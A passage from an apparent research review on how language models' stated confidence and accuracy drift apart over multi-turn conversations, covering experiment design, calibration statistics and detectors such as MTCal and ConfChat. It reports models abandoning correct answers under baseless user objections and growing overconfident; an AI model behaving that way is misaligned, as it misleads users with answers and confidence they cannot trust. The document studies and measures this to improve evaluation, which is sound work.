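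Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that performance did not drop in their games because the games involve no complicated arithmetic. This explanation is unconvincing because models lose more on some other tasks than on math. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave GPT-5.2 four of the tasks from Laban and Hayashi's benchmark. Its score fell from 94.5 to 69.6 on math problems, but from 90.2 to 35.6 on writing commands for software tools and from 96.3 to 49.4 on database queries.

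A better explanation comes from a translation task on which Laban and Hayashi found no loss in performance. GPT-4o scored 40.9 on a standard measure of translation quality when it received a document two sentences at a time, and 35.9 when it received the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation intact. They propose that models get lost when a task involves writing and revising something, has several requirements, and has an answer that can change completely with each new detail. A new clue can change the answer in the guessing games, but that answer is only a name, so the model has no draft to repair and can guess afresh from all the clues. This is still a hypothesis, and the translation test covered only two models.

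The prompts in the guessing games also left out the model's earlier guesses, whereas Laban and Hayashi's models could see their own earlier attempts. If those attempts caused the loss, removing them should undo it. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by between 0.137 and 0.224 when the task was revealed gradually. When the researchers replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and regenerated the final one, the average score rose by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss.

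That small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on commands for software tools and lowered them by 0.133 on code. On tasks scored as right or wrong, it turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Longer neutral replies gave almost the same result as short ones, so length was not the reason. The test may understate the harm that earlier replies do, because it kept the original user messages, which the simulated user had chosen partly in response to those replies.

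Li, Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone wrong. In 48.4% of the conversations with right-or-wrong tasks, at least one replacement led to a correct final answer. This figure overstates the effect of replacing a reply, because each conversation offered several chances to succeed and the models' outputs varied even at the least random setting. In a subset with a control for generating the later replies again, the average gain was 0.085.

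Results are equally mixed for other kinds of task. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports that deleting earlier replies improved accuracy on questions about videos by 2.4 to 12.1 points for all six models tested, but recovered only part of what was lost. Deletion can also hurt, and *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) suggests this is because a good earlier reply may restate a requirement the user mentioned only in passing, which helps the model remember it.

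Liu, Zhu and colleagues blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models assume they mean. For example, a model may take a user's next detail as approval of its previous answer. They had another model rewrite each conversation as one complete request, which raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5 to 72.6. Rewriting raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 20.3 points, compared with 1.1 for a summary and 2.9 for a memory tool, so forgetting is probably not the main problem. But rewriting also removes the model's earlier replies, so the gains could come from correcting misunderstandings or from removing the influence of those replies.

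The benchmark doesn't fit their further claim that larger models can't solve the problem because the necessary information is missing. Models have every detail by the end of a full conversation, and they do well when given the same details as a list. Their figure for the loss, a constant 60% across models, is actually roughly the share of performance the models kept, which ranged from 50.5% to 66.1%.

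The type of task therefore seems to explain more of the conflict than arithmetic does, and earlier replies seem to worsen results on some tasks. Putting the model's guesses back into the guessing games would be a simple check. If accuracy stayed the same, the games more likely did not show the loss because the model had no draft to revise.

However, calibration can change even when accuracy is stable. In the city game, replacing the dialogue with a summary lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average P(True) from 80.66% to 51.58% but raised Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence from 80.63% to 87.65%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found no matching changes in accuracy, so the format alone can widen or narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

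### An experiment to separate the three views

The three views make different predictions about the same conversations, so one experiment could test them together. A model would answer questions with definite answers, hard enough that it gets about 75% right. Researchers would measure the signed gap at turn 1 and then continue each conversation in eight ways, showing or hiding the model's answer and adding one of four messages:

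- Pushback names a different answer, whether or not the model's answer was right.
- A neutral follow-up asks the model to answer again.
- A placebo adds an empty exchange, as in the city game.
- A real clue makes the correct answer easier to find.

The table shows what each view, taken alone, predicts for the signed gap in the model's current answer, compared with turn 1.

| Message | Model's answer | Gap opens when the user objects | Gap opens when the model sees its answer | Gap is there from the first turn |
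|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | Shown | Grows as accuracy falls | Grows as confidence rises in answers it keeps | Already large, changes little |
| Pushback | Hidden | Grows as accuracy falls | Changes little | Already large, changes little |
| Neutral follow-up | Shown | Changes little | Grows as confidence rises | Already large, changes little |
| Neutral follow-up | Hidden | Changes little | Changes little | Already large, changes little |
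| Placebo | Shown | Changes little | Grows as confidence rises | Already large, changes little |
| Placebo | Hidden | Changes little | Changes little | Already large, changes little |
| Real clue | Shown | Does not grow | Larger than with the answer hidden | Shrinks as accuracy catches up |
| Real clue | Hidden | Does not grow | Does not grow | Shrinks as accuracy catches up |

The neutral follow-up is the best test of whether seeing an answer inflates confidence, because its two versions differ only in whether the answer is visible. Comparing pushback with the neutral follow-up while the answer is hidden isolates the effect of the objection. If the gap between confidence and correctness at turn 1 is much larger than any later growth, most of the mismatch existed from the start. If confidence rises after a placebo even with the answer hidden, that would fit neither of the first two columns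 of predictions and would suggest that confidence responds to the mere appearance of evidence.

Kumaran and colleagues tested roughly four of the eight combinations, using opposing advice as pushback and blank advice as the neutral follow-up. Compared with blank advice, opposing advice lowered Gemma 3 12B's confidence in its first answer, relative to Bayes' rule, by 0.301 when the answer was hidden and 0.124 when it was visible. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.158 and 0.386. Showing the first answer therefore reduced the effect of opposing advice on Gemma but increased it on GPT-4o, which is why both factors need to vary together. Limits at the top and bottom of the confidence scale may explain some of this difference.

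When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated text, the model once apologized that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". A placeholder used to hide an answer could likewise make a model doubt itself, so the experiment should include a fresh conversation with no earlier reply. Another version should show the answer but attribute it to someone else, and record confidence as well as changes of answer.

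Researchers should record confidence in the first, current and correct answers, using both token probabilities and stated numbers. With 1,000 questions in each combination, the standard error of a difference in the signed gap would be about 0.02, small enough to detect effects much smaller than the 0.21 rise in Gemma's confidence when it was shown its own answer.

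## Finding the turn where the gap opens in test data

An evaluator with an answer key can estimate the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) at each turn and look for the turn where it starts to grow. But the estimates are noisy, and some common ways of building test conversations can hide a real change or create a false one.

### Measuring every turn

The evaluator first has to fix the set of conversations, including the questions, the user's messages, the number of turns and the model version. Ideally, the evaluator also chooses the tolerance before seeing any results. If "Are you sure?" always comes at turn 3, the evaluator can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of the turn. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, put eight different challenges into each conversation and shuffled their order from trial to trial.

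At every turn, the model has to answer the original question and give its confidence. If the evaluator asks for these within the conversation, the request and the reply become part of the model's input at the next turn. This could change the results, because Li, Miao and colleagues found that writing a model's confidence into the conversation, which they did as a remedy for flips, made its later answers more stable. The evaluator can avoid this by copying the conversation at each turn, asking in the copy, then discarding it and continuing the original. In the leap-year example, the copy would end with "Will 2100 be a leap year? Give your answer and the probability that it is correct." The evaluator would then add the user's objection to the original, which never contained that request.

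The answer in the copy may differ from the one the user saw, so the evaluator can insert the original answer into the copy and ask only for a probability. When Kim and Kang did this with single questions, stated confidence changed by at most 0.022 for any combination of model and question set. The inserted answer should match the original word for word, because replacing one correct form of an answer with the dataset's standard form raised confidence by 0.114 on trivia questions.

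The grading rule also has to stay the same. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, and switching to exact matches lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 points. With a lenient rule, accuracy could also seem to rise just because replies get longer, since longer replies are more likely to contain the right words. Zhang, Li and colleagues limited this problem by telling models to answer in one to four words at every turn.

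### How much the estimates vary by chance

Most of the sampling error in the signed gap usually comes from accuracy, because each answer is simply right or wrong while confidence varies less. For $n$ conversations with accuracy $a$, the 95% margin is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy, this is about 10 points with 100 conversations and 25 points with 15. These are the intervals for the four-turn example from the start of the report, with a second column showing what they would be if 15 conversations had produced the same averages:

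| Turn | Signed gap | 95% interval, 100 conversations | 95% interval, 15 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 | −0.16 to 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.18 to 0.38 | 0.03 to 0.53 |

With 100 conversations, the whole interval at turn 3 is above the tolerance of 0.10, so the gap had very probably opened by then. But the interval at turn 2 extends to 0.14, so the gap may have opened at turn 2. Ruling that out would take about 440 conversations. With 15 conversations, the number of questions Harshavardhan used per model, an evaluator can barely tell a gap of 0.25 from no gap.

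These margins are accurate only if the conversations are independent. Five conversations about each of 20 questions provide less information than one conversation about each of 100 questions, because a model that has a fact wrong will probably get it wrong all five times.

To find out whether the gap has grown, the evaluator should compare each turn with turn 1 on the same questions. In the example, the gap grows by 0.23 between turns 1 and 3. If the two turns had used different questions, the margin of error on that growth would be about 0.13. With the same questions, the margin depends on how many answers changed. If 18 answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, it falls to about 0.08. If 30 went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, it is 0.12, almost the same as with different questions.

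A paired bootstrap handles both accuracy and confidence without a formula. The evaluator draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the turns for each question together, recalculates the growth in the gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Kim and Kang used such intervals when comparing stated confidence with token probability. Changing the preceding text seemed to reverse which measure had the higher AUROC in 13 of 20 cases, but the intervals supported only 8 of these reversals.

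### Why ECE is too high in small samples

The signed gap is about as likely to come out too high as too low. ECE tends to come out too high because it takes the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so chance differences add up instead of canceling. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins each time. The true error was zero, but the estimates were consistently large.

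Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers, all with confidence close to 0.80. If the evaluator sorts them into ten bins of ten answers, the accuracy in a typical bin will differ from 0.80 by about 0.10 by chance, so the expected calibration error (ECE) will average about 0.10. With five bins of 20, it will average about 0.07. Using fewer bins reduces this bias but can hide real calibration errors, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. With a single bin, ECE is the size of the signed gap. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size.

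This bias can look like a loss of calibration over a conversation. If only 25 of the 100 conversations reach turn 5, the same perfectly calibrated model will have an average ECE of about 0.13 at that turn with five bins, compared with 0.07 at turn 1. Pooling the turns would enlarge the sample but hide the change. Zhang, Li and colleagues report an ECE of 26.41% at turn 2 for Llama's token probability on TriviaQA, but 9.36% over all turns.

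Roelofs and colleagues estimate that with fewer than 500 answers, only a calibration error above 10% can be detected reliably, and that detecting an error of 2% takes more than 10,000. They used a version of ECE that squares the differences, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the ordinary one. They recommend putting equal numbers of answers in each bin, then either using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, or estimating the error due to chance and subtracting it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) finds that subtraction helps most when there are many bins or few answers, and late turns usually have few answers. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

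An evaluator can also use simulation to check whether an ECE could be due to chance. A computer randomly marks each answer right or wrong, with the probability of "right" equal to the model's confidence in that answer, and then calculates the ECE from those marks. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times to find the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated model would produce with the same number of answers and the same confidences. A measured ECE within that range is not evidence of miscalibration.

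The average Brier score (squared error) avoids bins altogether. Its drawback is that it gets worse when questions get harder, even if calibration is perfect. If every answer at a turn has confidence $c$ and accuracy is $a$, then

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + (c-a)^2$$

For the average confidences in the four-turn example, this gives 0.172 at turn 1 and 0.303 at turn 3. Only about half of the increase comes from the larger gap, and the rest would have occurred even if confidence had fallen with accuracy. The Brier score also rewards discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On SciQ, Zhang, Li and colleagues found almost the same Brier score for Llama's stated confidence and token probability (23.35% and 23.43%), although their pooled ECEs were 20.30% and 12.05%. Stated confidence presumably made up for its worse calibration with better discrimination.

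Smoothed ECE also compares confidence with accuracy, but it replaces the bins with kernel regression, as *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) explains. Kernel regression estimates accuracy at each confidence level from all the answers, giving the most weight to those with similar confidence. An answer at 0.799 and one at 0.801 therefore never end up on opposite sides of a boundary. The analyst still has to choose the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights fall off. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses a fixed width of 0.05 for its reliability diagrams. Smoothing makes the result less sensitive to arbitrary choices, but it can't make up for a lack of data.

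The signed gap, reported with an interval, is probably the best main measure for finding a divergence point, because it has little bias and shows whether confidence is above or below accuracy. ECE or smoothed ECE is a useful check for errors that cancel out in the signed gap.

### A test that adds up the evidence

A gap may be too small to stand out at any one turn but still persist for many turns. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is good at detecting such changes. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, adapt it to calibration. A simple version for the signed gap keeps a running sum that starts at zero:

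$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \text{gap}_t - \text{baseline} - \text{allowance})$$

The allowance is the amount of overconfidence that the test ignores at each turn. It is usually half the smallest change worth detecting quickly, so an allowance of 0.05 suits a tolerance of 0.10. The test raises an alarm when the sum passes a chosen level.

With a baseline of zero and an allowance of 0.05, the example works out as follows:

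| Turn | Signed gap | Gap minus allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

If the alarm level is 0.20, the alarm comes at turn 3. A steady gap of 0.09 would also cause an alarm, at turn 6, although it never exceeds the tolerance of 0.10. The alarm therefore does not always mark the divergence point.

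A baseline of zero tests whether the model is overconfident, so a model that was badly overconfident from the first turn would set off the alarm immediately. To test whether the gap grows during the conversation, the evaluator can use the gap at turn 1 as the baseline. In the example, the sums are then 0, 0, 0.18 and 0.39, and the alarm comes at turn 4. A difference of 0.02 in the baseline moved the alarm by one turn, so the sums are worth reporting along with the turn at which they crossed the threshold.

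The alarm level should come from conversations known to be stable, such as those with neutral follow-ups in which a large sample has shown no growth in the gap. The evaluator draws many batches of 100 from these conversations, with replacement, records the highest running sum in each batch, and sets the alarm level so that only 5% of batches exceed it. A lower level would detect real changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

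*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives common defaults of 0.5 standard deviations for the allowance and 4 for the alarm level. With 100 conversations, these would be about 0.02 and 0.17, and the alarm would again come at turn 3. But such rules usually assume that successive measurements are independent, and here the same conversations appear at every turn, so an answer that is wrong at turn 2 will probably still be wrong at turn 3.

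Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer a confidence of 0.78 and never changes an answer. If fewer answers than expected are correct at turn 1, the same shortfall repeats at every later turn. With a baseline of zero and an alarm level of 0.20, the chance of a false alarm within four turns is under 1% with 100 conversations but roughly 20% with 15. Drawing whole conversations from a stable set preserves this dependence between turns, so the alarm level accounts for it.

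Franck and colleagues use a more refined version that scores each answer separately. It compares how likely the result would be if the model were calibrated with how likely it would be under a specific miscalibration, such as the true odds being half what the model's confidence implies. At a confidence of 0.80, the odds would then be 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and the probability of being right would be 0.67. A wrong answer adds log(0.33/0.20), or 0.51, to the sum, and a right answer subtracts 0.18. In their simulations with answers coming one at a time, the test took an average of 38 answers to detect halved odds. When the model was calibrated, the test gave a false alarm about once in 200 or more answers.

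### Testing many turns at once

An evaluator who tests ten turns separately at the 5% level has up to a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of turns. For ten turns, this widens each interval from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the four-turn example, which has only three comparisons with turn 1, the growth of 0.23 at turn 3 is still clearly significant after the correction. The cumulative-sum test needs no further correction if the evaluator sets the alarm level using the highest sum over the whole conversation.

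Choosing a turn because its gap looks large tends to exaggerate that gap, since some of its size may be due to chance. One solution is to use half the questions to find the turn and the other half to estimate the gap there.

### Conversations that drop out

All of this assumes that the same conversations continue to the last turn, but Zhang, Li and colleagues ended each one once the model changed its answer. This affects only their results after turn 2, because every conversation got a second turn.

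Suppose a model starts with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. At each later turn, the user objects, and the model replaces a quarter of its remaining original right answers and half of its remaining original wrong ones. The replacements are always wrong, and the model never changes them again. Its confidence stays at 0.80.

| Turn | Conversations left if they stop after a change | Accuracy among those | Signed gap among those | Accuracy over all 100 | Signed gap over all 100 |
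|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 0.00 | 80% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 100 | 60% | 0.20 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 70 | 64% | 0.16 | 45% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 50 | 68% | 0.13 | 34% | 0.46 |

The gap between the model's confidence and its correctness is still growing after turn 2. The model appears to recover in the dataset that stops conversations early because the conversations that remain are mostly those in which it was right and kept its answer.

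Other datasets select conversations by their first answer. Li, Miao and colleagues kept only questions that the model first answered correctly, as did Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. This makes sense for studying how models lose right answers, but it sets accuracy at turn 1 to 100%, so accuracy can only fall. If a model gets a kind of question right 70% of the time, at random, and the evaluator keeps only its initial successes, its accuracy will fall from 100% to 70% when it answers again, even in a fresh session.

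One way to keep the sample from shrinking is to keep counting conversations after they end. In their stick-or-switch test, Guo, Yan and colleagues reported the share of all the original questions on which the model had kept the target answer at every turn so far, so a question counted as zero from the turn the model switched. This measures how firmly a model holds an answer, but it can't give a signed gap, because a conversation that has ended has no later confidence to measure.

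The best solution is to continue every conversation to the last turn, whatever the model answers. If that is impossible, as with logs of real chats, the evaluator should report how many conversations remain at each turn and compare their results at that turn with the same conversations' results at turn 1. It also helps to calculate how much the missing conversations could change the accuracy. In the example, 34 of the 50 conversations that remain at turn 4 are right, so accuracy over all 100 could be anywhere from 34%, if the missing 50 would all have been wrong, to 84%, if they would all have been right.

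### Controls for the number of turns

Even a clear growth in the gap at turn 3 may have little to do with what the user said there. Control conversations help separate the possible causes. The most basic control repeats the question in fresh sessions. Any trend across those sessions must come from chance or a measurement fault, such as the probable scoring problem in Harshavardhan's study.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) shows why neutral follow-ups and placebo turns are needed too. In tests of eight models, accuracy was 5.55 points lower when the user proposed a change to the task and then accepted it, and 8.06 points lower when the user then rejected it. But a neutral clarification that didn't change the task also lowered accuracy by 4.43 points, which leaves only 1.12 and 3.63 points for the proposals themselves.

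The same study put the proposals into a single message and still found losses of 5.74 and 7.52 points. A model may therefore struggle with text that describes two versions of a task, even in a single turn. Single-message controls like this are useful because they remove the turns but keep most of the content. *TurnWise* (2026) uses one to compare each model's reply in a conversation with its reply to an equivalent single prompt.

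Comparing conversations with a different set of single questions is much less informative. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in a crisis, reports an average score of 0.685 on tasks with several turns and 0.742 on tasks with one. It does not attribute the difference to the extra turns, because the longer tasks may be harder or graded more strictly.

### Answers without a clear key

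The turn where the gap opens is hardest to find when nobody can say for certain whether an answer is right. *DistressBench* tried to measure how replies got worse from turn to turn, but the clinicians who rated individual turns agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of about 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the same conversations, they agreed fairly well about the final turn (0.64). The researchers rightly withdrew the turn-by-turn measure, because no statistical test can find the turn in ratings this unreliable.

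An evaluator should check how well graders agree on a small sample before grading every turn. Agreement may improve if graders judge specific factual claims instead of whole replies. If another language model does the grading, the same one should grade every turn, and it should preferably come from a different developer than the model being tested. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checks chatbots' replies for violations of a set of requirements, uses judges from other companies because a judge may favor models from its own company.

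Random grading errors don't cancel out, either. Suppose a grader gives the wrong grade 10% of the time. In the four-turn example, measured accuracy would fall from 78% to about 72% at turn 1, but only from 60% to 58% at turn 3, where there are more wrong answers to mistakenly mark right. The gap at turn 1 would appear to be 0.08 instead of 0.02, and its growth by turn 3 would appear to be 0.19 instead of 0.23, so more of the gap would seem to have been there from the start.

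## Detecting the gap while a conversation is under way

During a conversation, there is usually no answer key to check the assistant against. A detector can read the assistant's stated confidence directly, but it has to estimate the chance that the answer is right. If the assistant states 90% confidence and the detector estimates a 60% chance, the estimated signed gap is 0.30. The detector can base its estimate on the model's internal activity, on how probable the answer looks outside the conversation, or on the course of the dialogue so far.

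### Reading the model's internal states

Zhang, Li and colleagues, who measured how calibration worsens after an objection, also built a detector called MTCal. A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. MTCal averages the final hidden states over the conversation and the current answer, then passes the average through a small two-layer network that outputs a confidence score. Training changes only this small network, not the language model.

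The network needs a target for each training answer. Targets of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones tend to push scores toward the extremes. ECE can't serve as the target either, because it depends on sorting answers into bins, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. The researchers instead sorted the training answers at each turn into bins by token probability and used each bin's accuracy as the target:

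$$L = \frac{L_1 + \dots + L_N}{N}, \qquad L_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\left(\text{Acc}_{tk} - c_t^i\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of conversations, $L_i$ is the average squared error in conversation $i$, $T_i$ is its number of turns, $c_t^i$ is the network's score at turn $t$, and $\text{Acc}_{tk}$ is the accuracy of the bin $k$ that contains the answer. Suppose 100 training answers at turn 2 had token probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9, and 55 of them were right. The target for each answer, right or wrong, is then 0.55.

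The table shows ECE, in percent, at turn 2, just after the first objection. Platt scaling is a standard correction that fits one curve to the token probabilities. The "turns pooled" column shows results for the same network as MTCal, trained without separate targets for each turn.

| Model and question set | Token probability | Platt scaling | Turns pooled | MTCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 26.41 | 26.44 | 21.29 | 2.31 |
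| Llama 3.1 8B, SciQ | 21.56 | 13.36 | 16.30 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 34.97 | 33.81 | 11.89 | 6.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 33.38 | 28.89 | 14.48 | 3.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 15.46 | 9.99 | 16.42 | 9.15 |

Llama's ECE of 2.31% on TriviaQA is about as low as this test could measure. With 1,000 test questions, even a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly over ten bins would have an average ECE of about 3% by chance. Pooling the turns raises the error to 21.29%, so most of the improvement there comes from giving each turn its own targets. MTCal helped least with Gemma on TriviaQA, where it barely beat Platt scaling.

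A detector also has to tell right answers from wrong ones, which a low ECE doesn't guarantee. Zhang, Li and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure this directly, and Llama's Brier score on TriviaQA improved only from 22.17% to 20.01%. Because the targets depend only on the turn and the token probability, a table of the accuracy for each combination would fit them exactly without hidden states, and would have been a useful comparison.

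In one published example, MTCal's score does seem to track correctness. Asked to name the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, the model correctly answered Henry IV and kept that answer through two objections, while the score rose from 0.65 to 0.69 and then 0.75. When the model switched to Henry of Grosmont, the score fell to 0.44. The network may simply have learned to lower the score when the answer changes, since models in these conversations abandoned right answers far more often than they corrected wrong ones.

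A network trained on TriviaQA did almost as well on SciQ and Natural Questions as networks trained on those sets. This is good evidence that MTCal transfers to new questions, but not that it transfers to new kinds of conversation, because all three sets have short factual answers and the user always objects at turn 2. The network was never trained on a second turn without an objection, so it might score a good answer too low when the user hasn't objected.

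The meaning of hidden states can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a detector on the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to general yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which a model makes mystical claims about chakras. The detector still worked on general science questions, but it scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. Gemma's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, so the detector would have marked the model's mistakes as correct. The conversation was an extreme case of role-play, and the reversal was much weaker after clearly fictional stories. MTCal should be less vulnerable because it trains on answers given within conversations, but only if those conversations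 resemble the ones it will monitor.

MTCal also requires access to the model's weights. A developer could run it on its own assistant, but outsiders could use it only on open models. It gives each reply a single score, which is of limited use when a reply contains ten claims.

### Using the score to choose words

Zhang, Li and colleagues also use MTCal's score to influence what the model writes. At each step, their method, ConfChat, takes the five most probable next tokens and scores each one:

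$$s_t(y) = \lambda\,\hat p_t(y) + (1-\lambda)\,c_t(y)$$

Here $\hat p_t(y)$ is the probability of token $y$ at turn $t$, $c_t(y)$ is MTCal's score if the model writes that token, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. After the first turn, ConfChat adds each token's score from the first turn to its current score and picks the token with the highest total.

In the leap-year example, suppose the objection makes "Yes" more probable than "No":

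| Token | Probability, first turn | MTCal, first turn | Score, first turn | Probability after objection | MTCal after objection | Score after objection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.25 |
| Yes | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

"Yes" would win narrowly on the current turn alone, but "No" wins on the total, so the assistant keeps its correct answer.

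If a token is among the five candidates at only one of the two turns, ConfChat counts only that turn's score. A new answer that was not among the first turn's candidates therefore needs a single score higher than the combined scores of an answer that was a candidate at both turns. This helps against baseless pressure, but it could also preserve a wrong answer after the user supplies a real correction. The objections in the experiment contained no evidence, so the results don't show how often ConfChat would resist a real correction.

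ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by an average of 1.30% and kept accuracy fairly stable over later turns. It is slow because the model processes five candidates for every token it generates.

A simpler method, confidence-aware response generation, tells the model its own confidence. Li, Miao and colleagues write the token probability of each answer into the conversation history, so the model can take it into account at the next turn. GPT-4o initially answered about 78% of the questions correctly. Over eight rounds of objections, its accuracy averaged 74.8% with these probabilities and 71.3% without them, so it kept roughly 96% of its right answers instead of 91%. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that this method worked better than a general warning about misleading users, but not as well as ConfChat.

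The simpler method did not help newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) report that GPT-5.1's average accuracy after objections was 98.50% without numbers, 98.29% with its real token probabilities, and 98.88% with random numbers between 0.5 and 1. They suggest that writing down any number helps. But they also report 98.92% for the same model without numbers, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

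Their explanation for the failure is more convincing. The token probabilities averaged 93.5%, varied little, and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.57). By the time a reasoning model writes its answer, its reasoning may have made that answer almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning is wrong.

### Reading the answer outside the conversation

If the text before an answer inflates its probability, a detector can leave most of that text out. When Zhang, Li and colleagues did this, keeping only the original question, most of Llama's overconfidence disappeared. The table adds the other two models and compares the resulting ECE with the error at turn 2 when each model had the whole conversation. (They don't name the question set for the shortened version, but their figures for MTCal indicate TriviaQA.)

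| Model | Whole conversation, turn 2 | Question only, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.41 | 7.56 | 8.13 | 8.25 | 7.00 | 9.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.38 | 23.58 | 24.65 | 23.20 | 20.38 | 22.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.46 | 9.17 | 10.28 | 10.95 | 11.34 | 10.66 |

Llama's error stays roughly level over the five turns. Differences of about a point mean little here, because Llama's error at turn 1 was 6.43 in the main experiment and 7.56 in this one, even though the two methods should have the same input at that turn.

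The improvement probably occurs because the two probabilities measure different things. Within the conversation, token probability measures how likely the answer is to come next after everything the user has said. If the user has just written "I would say the answer should be A", A becomes a likely continuation whether or not it is true. With only the question, the probability depends much more on what the model learned in training. In the leap-year example, "Yes" might have a probability of 0.90 after the user's objection but only 0.20 after the question alone. A drop that large is a warning sign even when the correct answer is unknown.

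Qwen's error also stays level, but at more than 20 points. Taking an answer out of the conversation can remove overconfidence that the conversation added, but not overconfidence that was there from the first turn. If a model has learned a popular misconception, the wrong answer will look just as probable outside the conversation as in it.

An extra model can correct some of this remaining error. Apricot, an earlier method Zhang, Li and colleagues tested for comparison, trains a separate language model to predict accuracy from the text of the question and answer. Its errors were 10.00 to 11.80 for Qwen and 5.18 to 7.33 for Llama. MTCal, which used the whole conversation, had lower errors for both models at every turn, so the history contains useful information. But Apricot's errors for Llama were at most about three points higher, and it doesn't need access to the assistant's weights.

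A fresh context also seems to help when models rate their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models' ratings of their own code separated working from failing code with an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation and 0.92 in the conversation where they had written it. It is probably best not to tell the model that the answer is its own. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested the same counterarguments with and without a label attributing them to the model, and the label made seven models change their answers an average of 7.1 percentage points more often.

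The main limitation of checking answers this way is that many messages make no sense alone. Huang and colleagues estimate that only 36.4% of user turns in real multi-turn conversations are self-contained. A detector can't judge the reply to "use t-SNE instead" without knowing what the user was trying to do. One compromise, used in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, is to keep the user's messages and remove most of the assistant's, but this also keeps any baseless objections the user made.

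Removing those objections can also remove real evidence. If a user adds a test result that rules out the first diagnosis, a correct new diagnosis may look improbable given only the original question. When information arrives gradually, a detector could instead estimate whether there is enough to settle the answer, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues do with P(Sufficient). Separating evidence from pressure is harder, and a detector that only compares an answer's probability inside and outside the conversation can't do it.

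### Predicting the first wrong answer

A detector can also estimate risk from how the conversation is going, without using the answers. Li, Krishnan and Padman did this in *Time-To-Inconsistency* with survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for an event to happen, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. Here the event is the model's first wrong answer.

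If $T$ is the turn of the first wrong answer, the hazard at turn $t$ is the chance of failing at that turn for a conversation that has not failed before:

$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t)$$

Survival is the chance of getting past turn $t$ without any wrong answer, which is the product of the chances of getting through each turn:

$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(u)\bigr)$$

If the hazards at the first three objections are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the probability of surviving all three is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.68. Conversations that end without a wrong answer still count, because they show that the model gave none up to that point.

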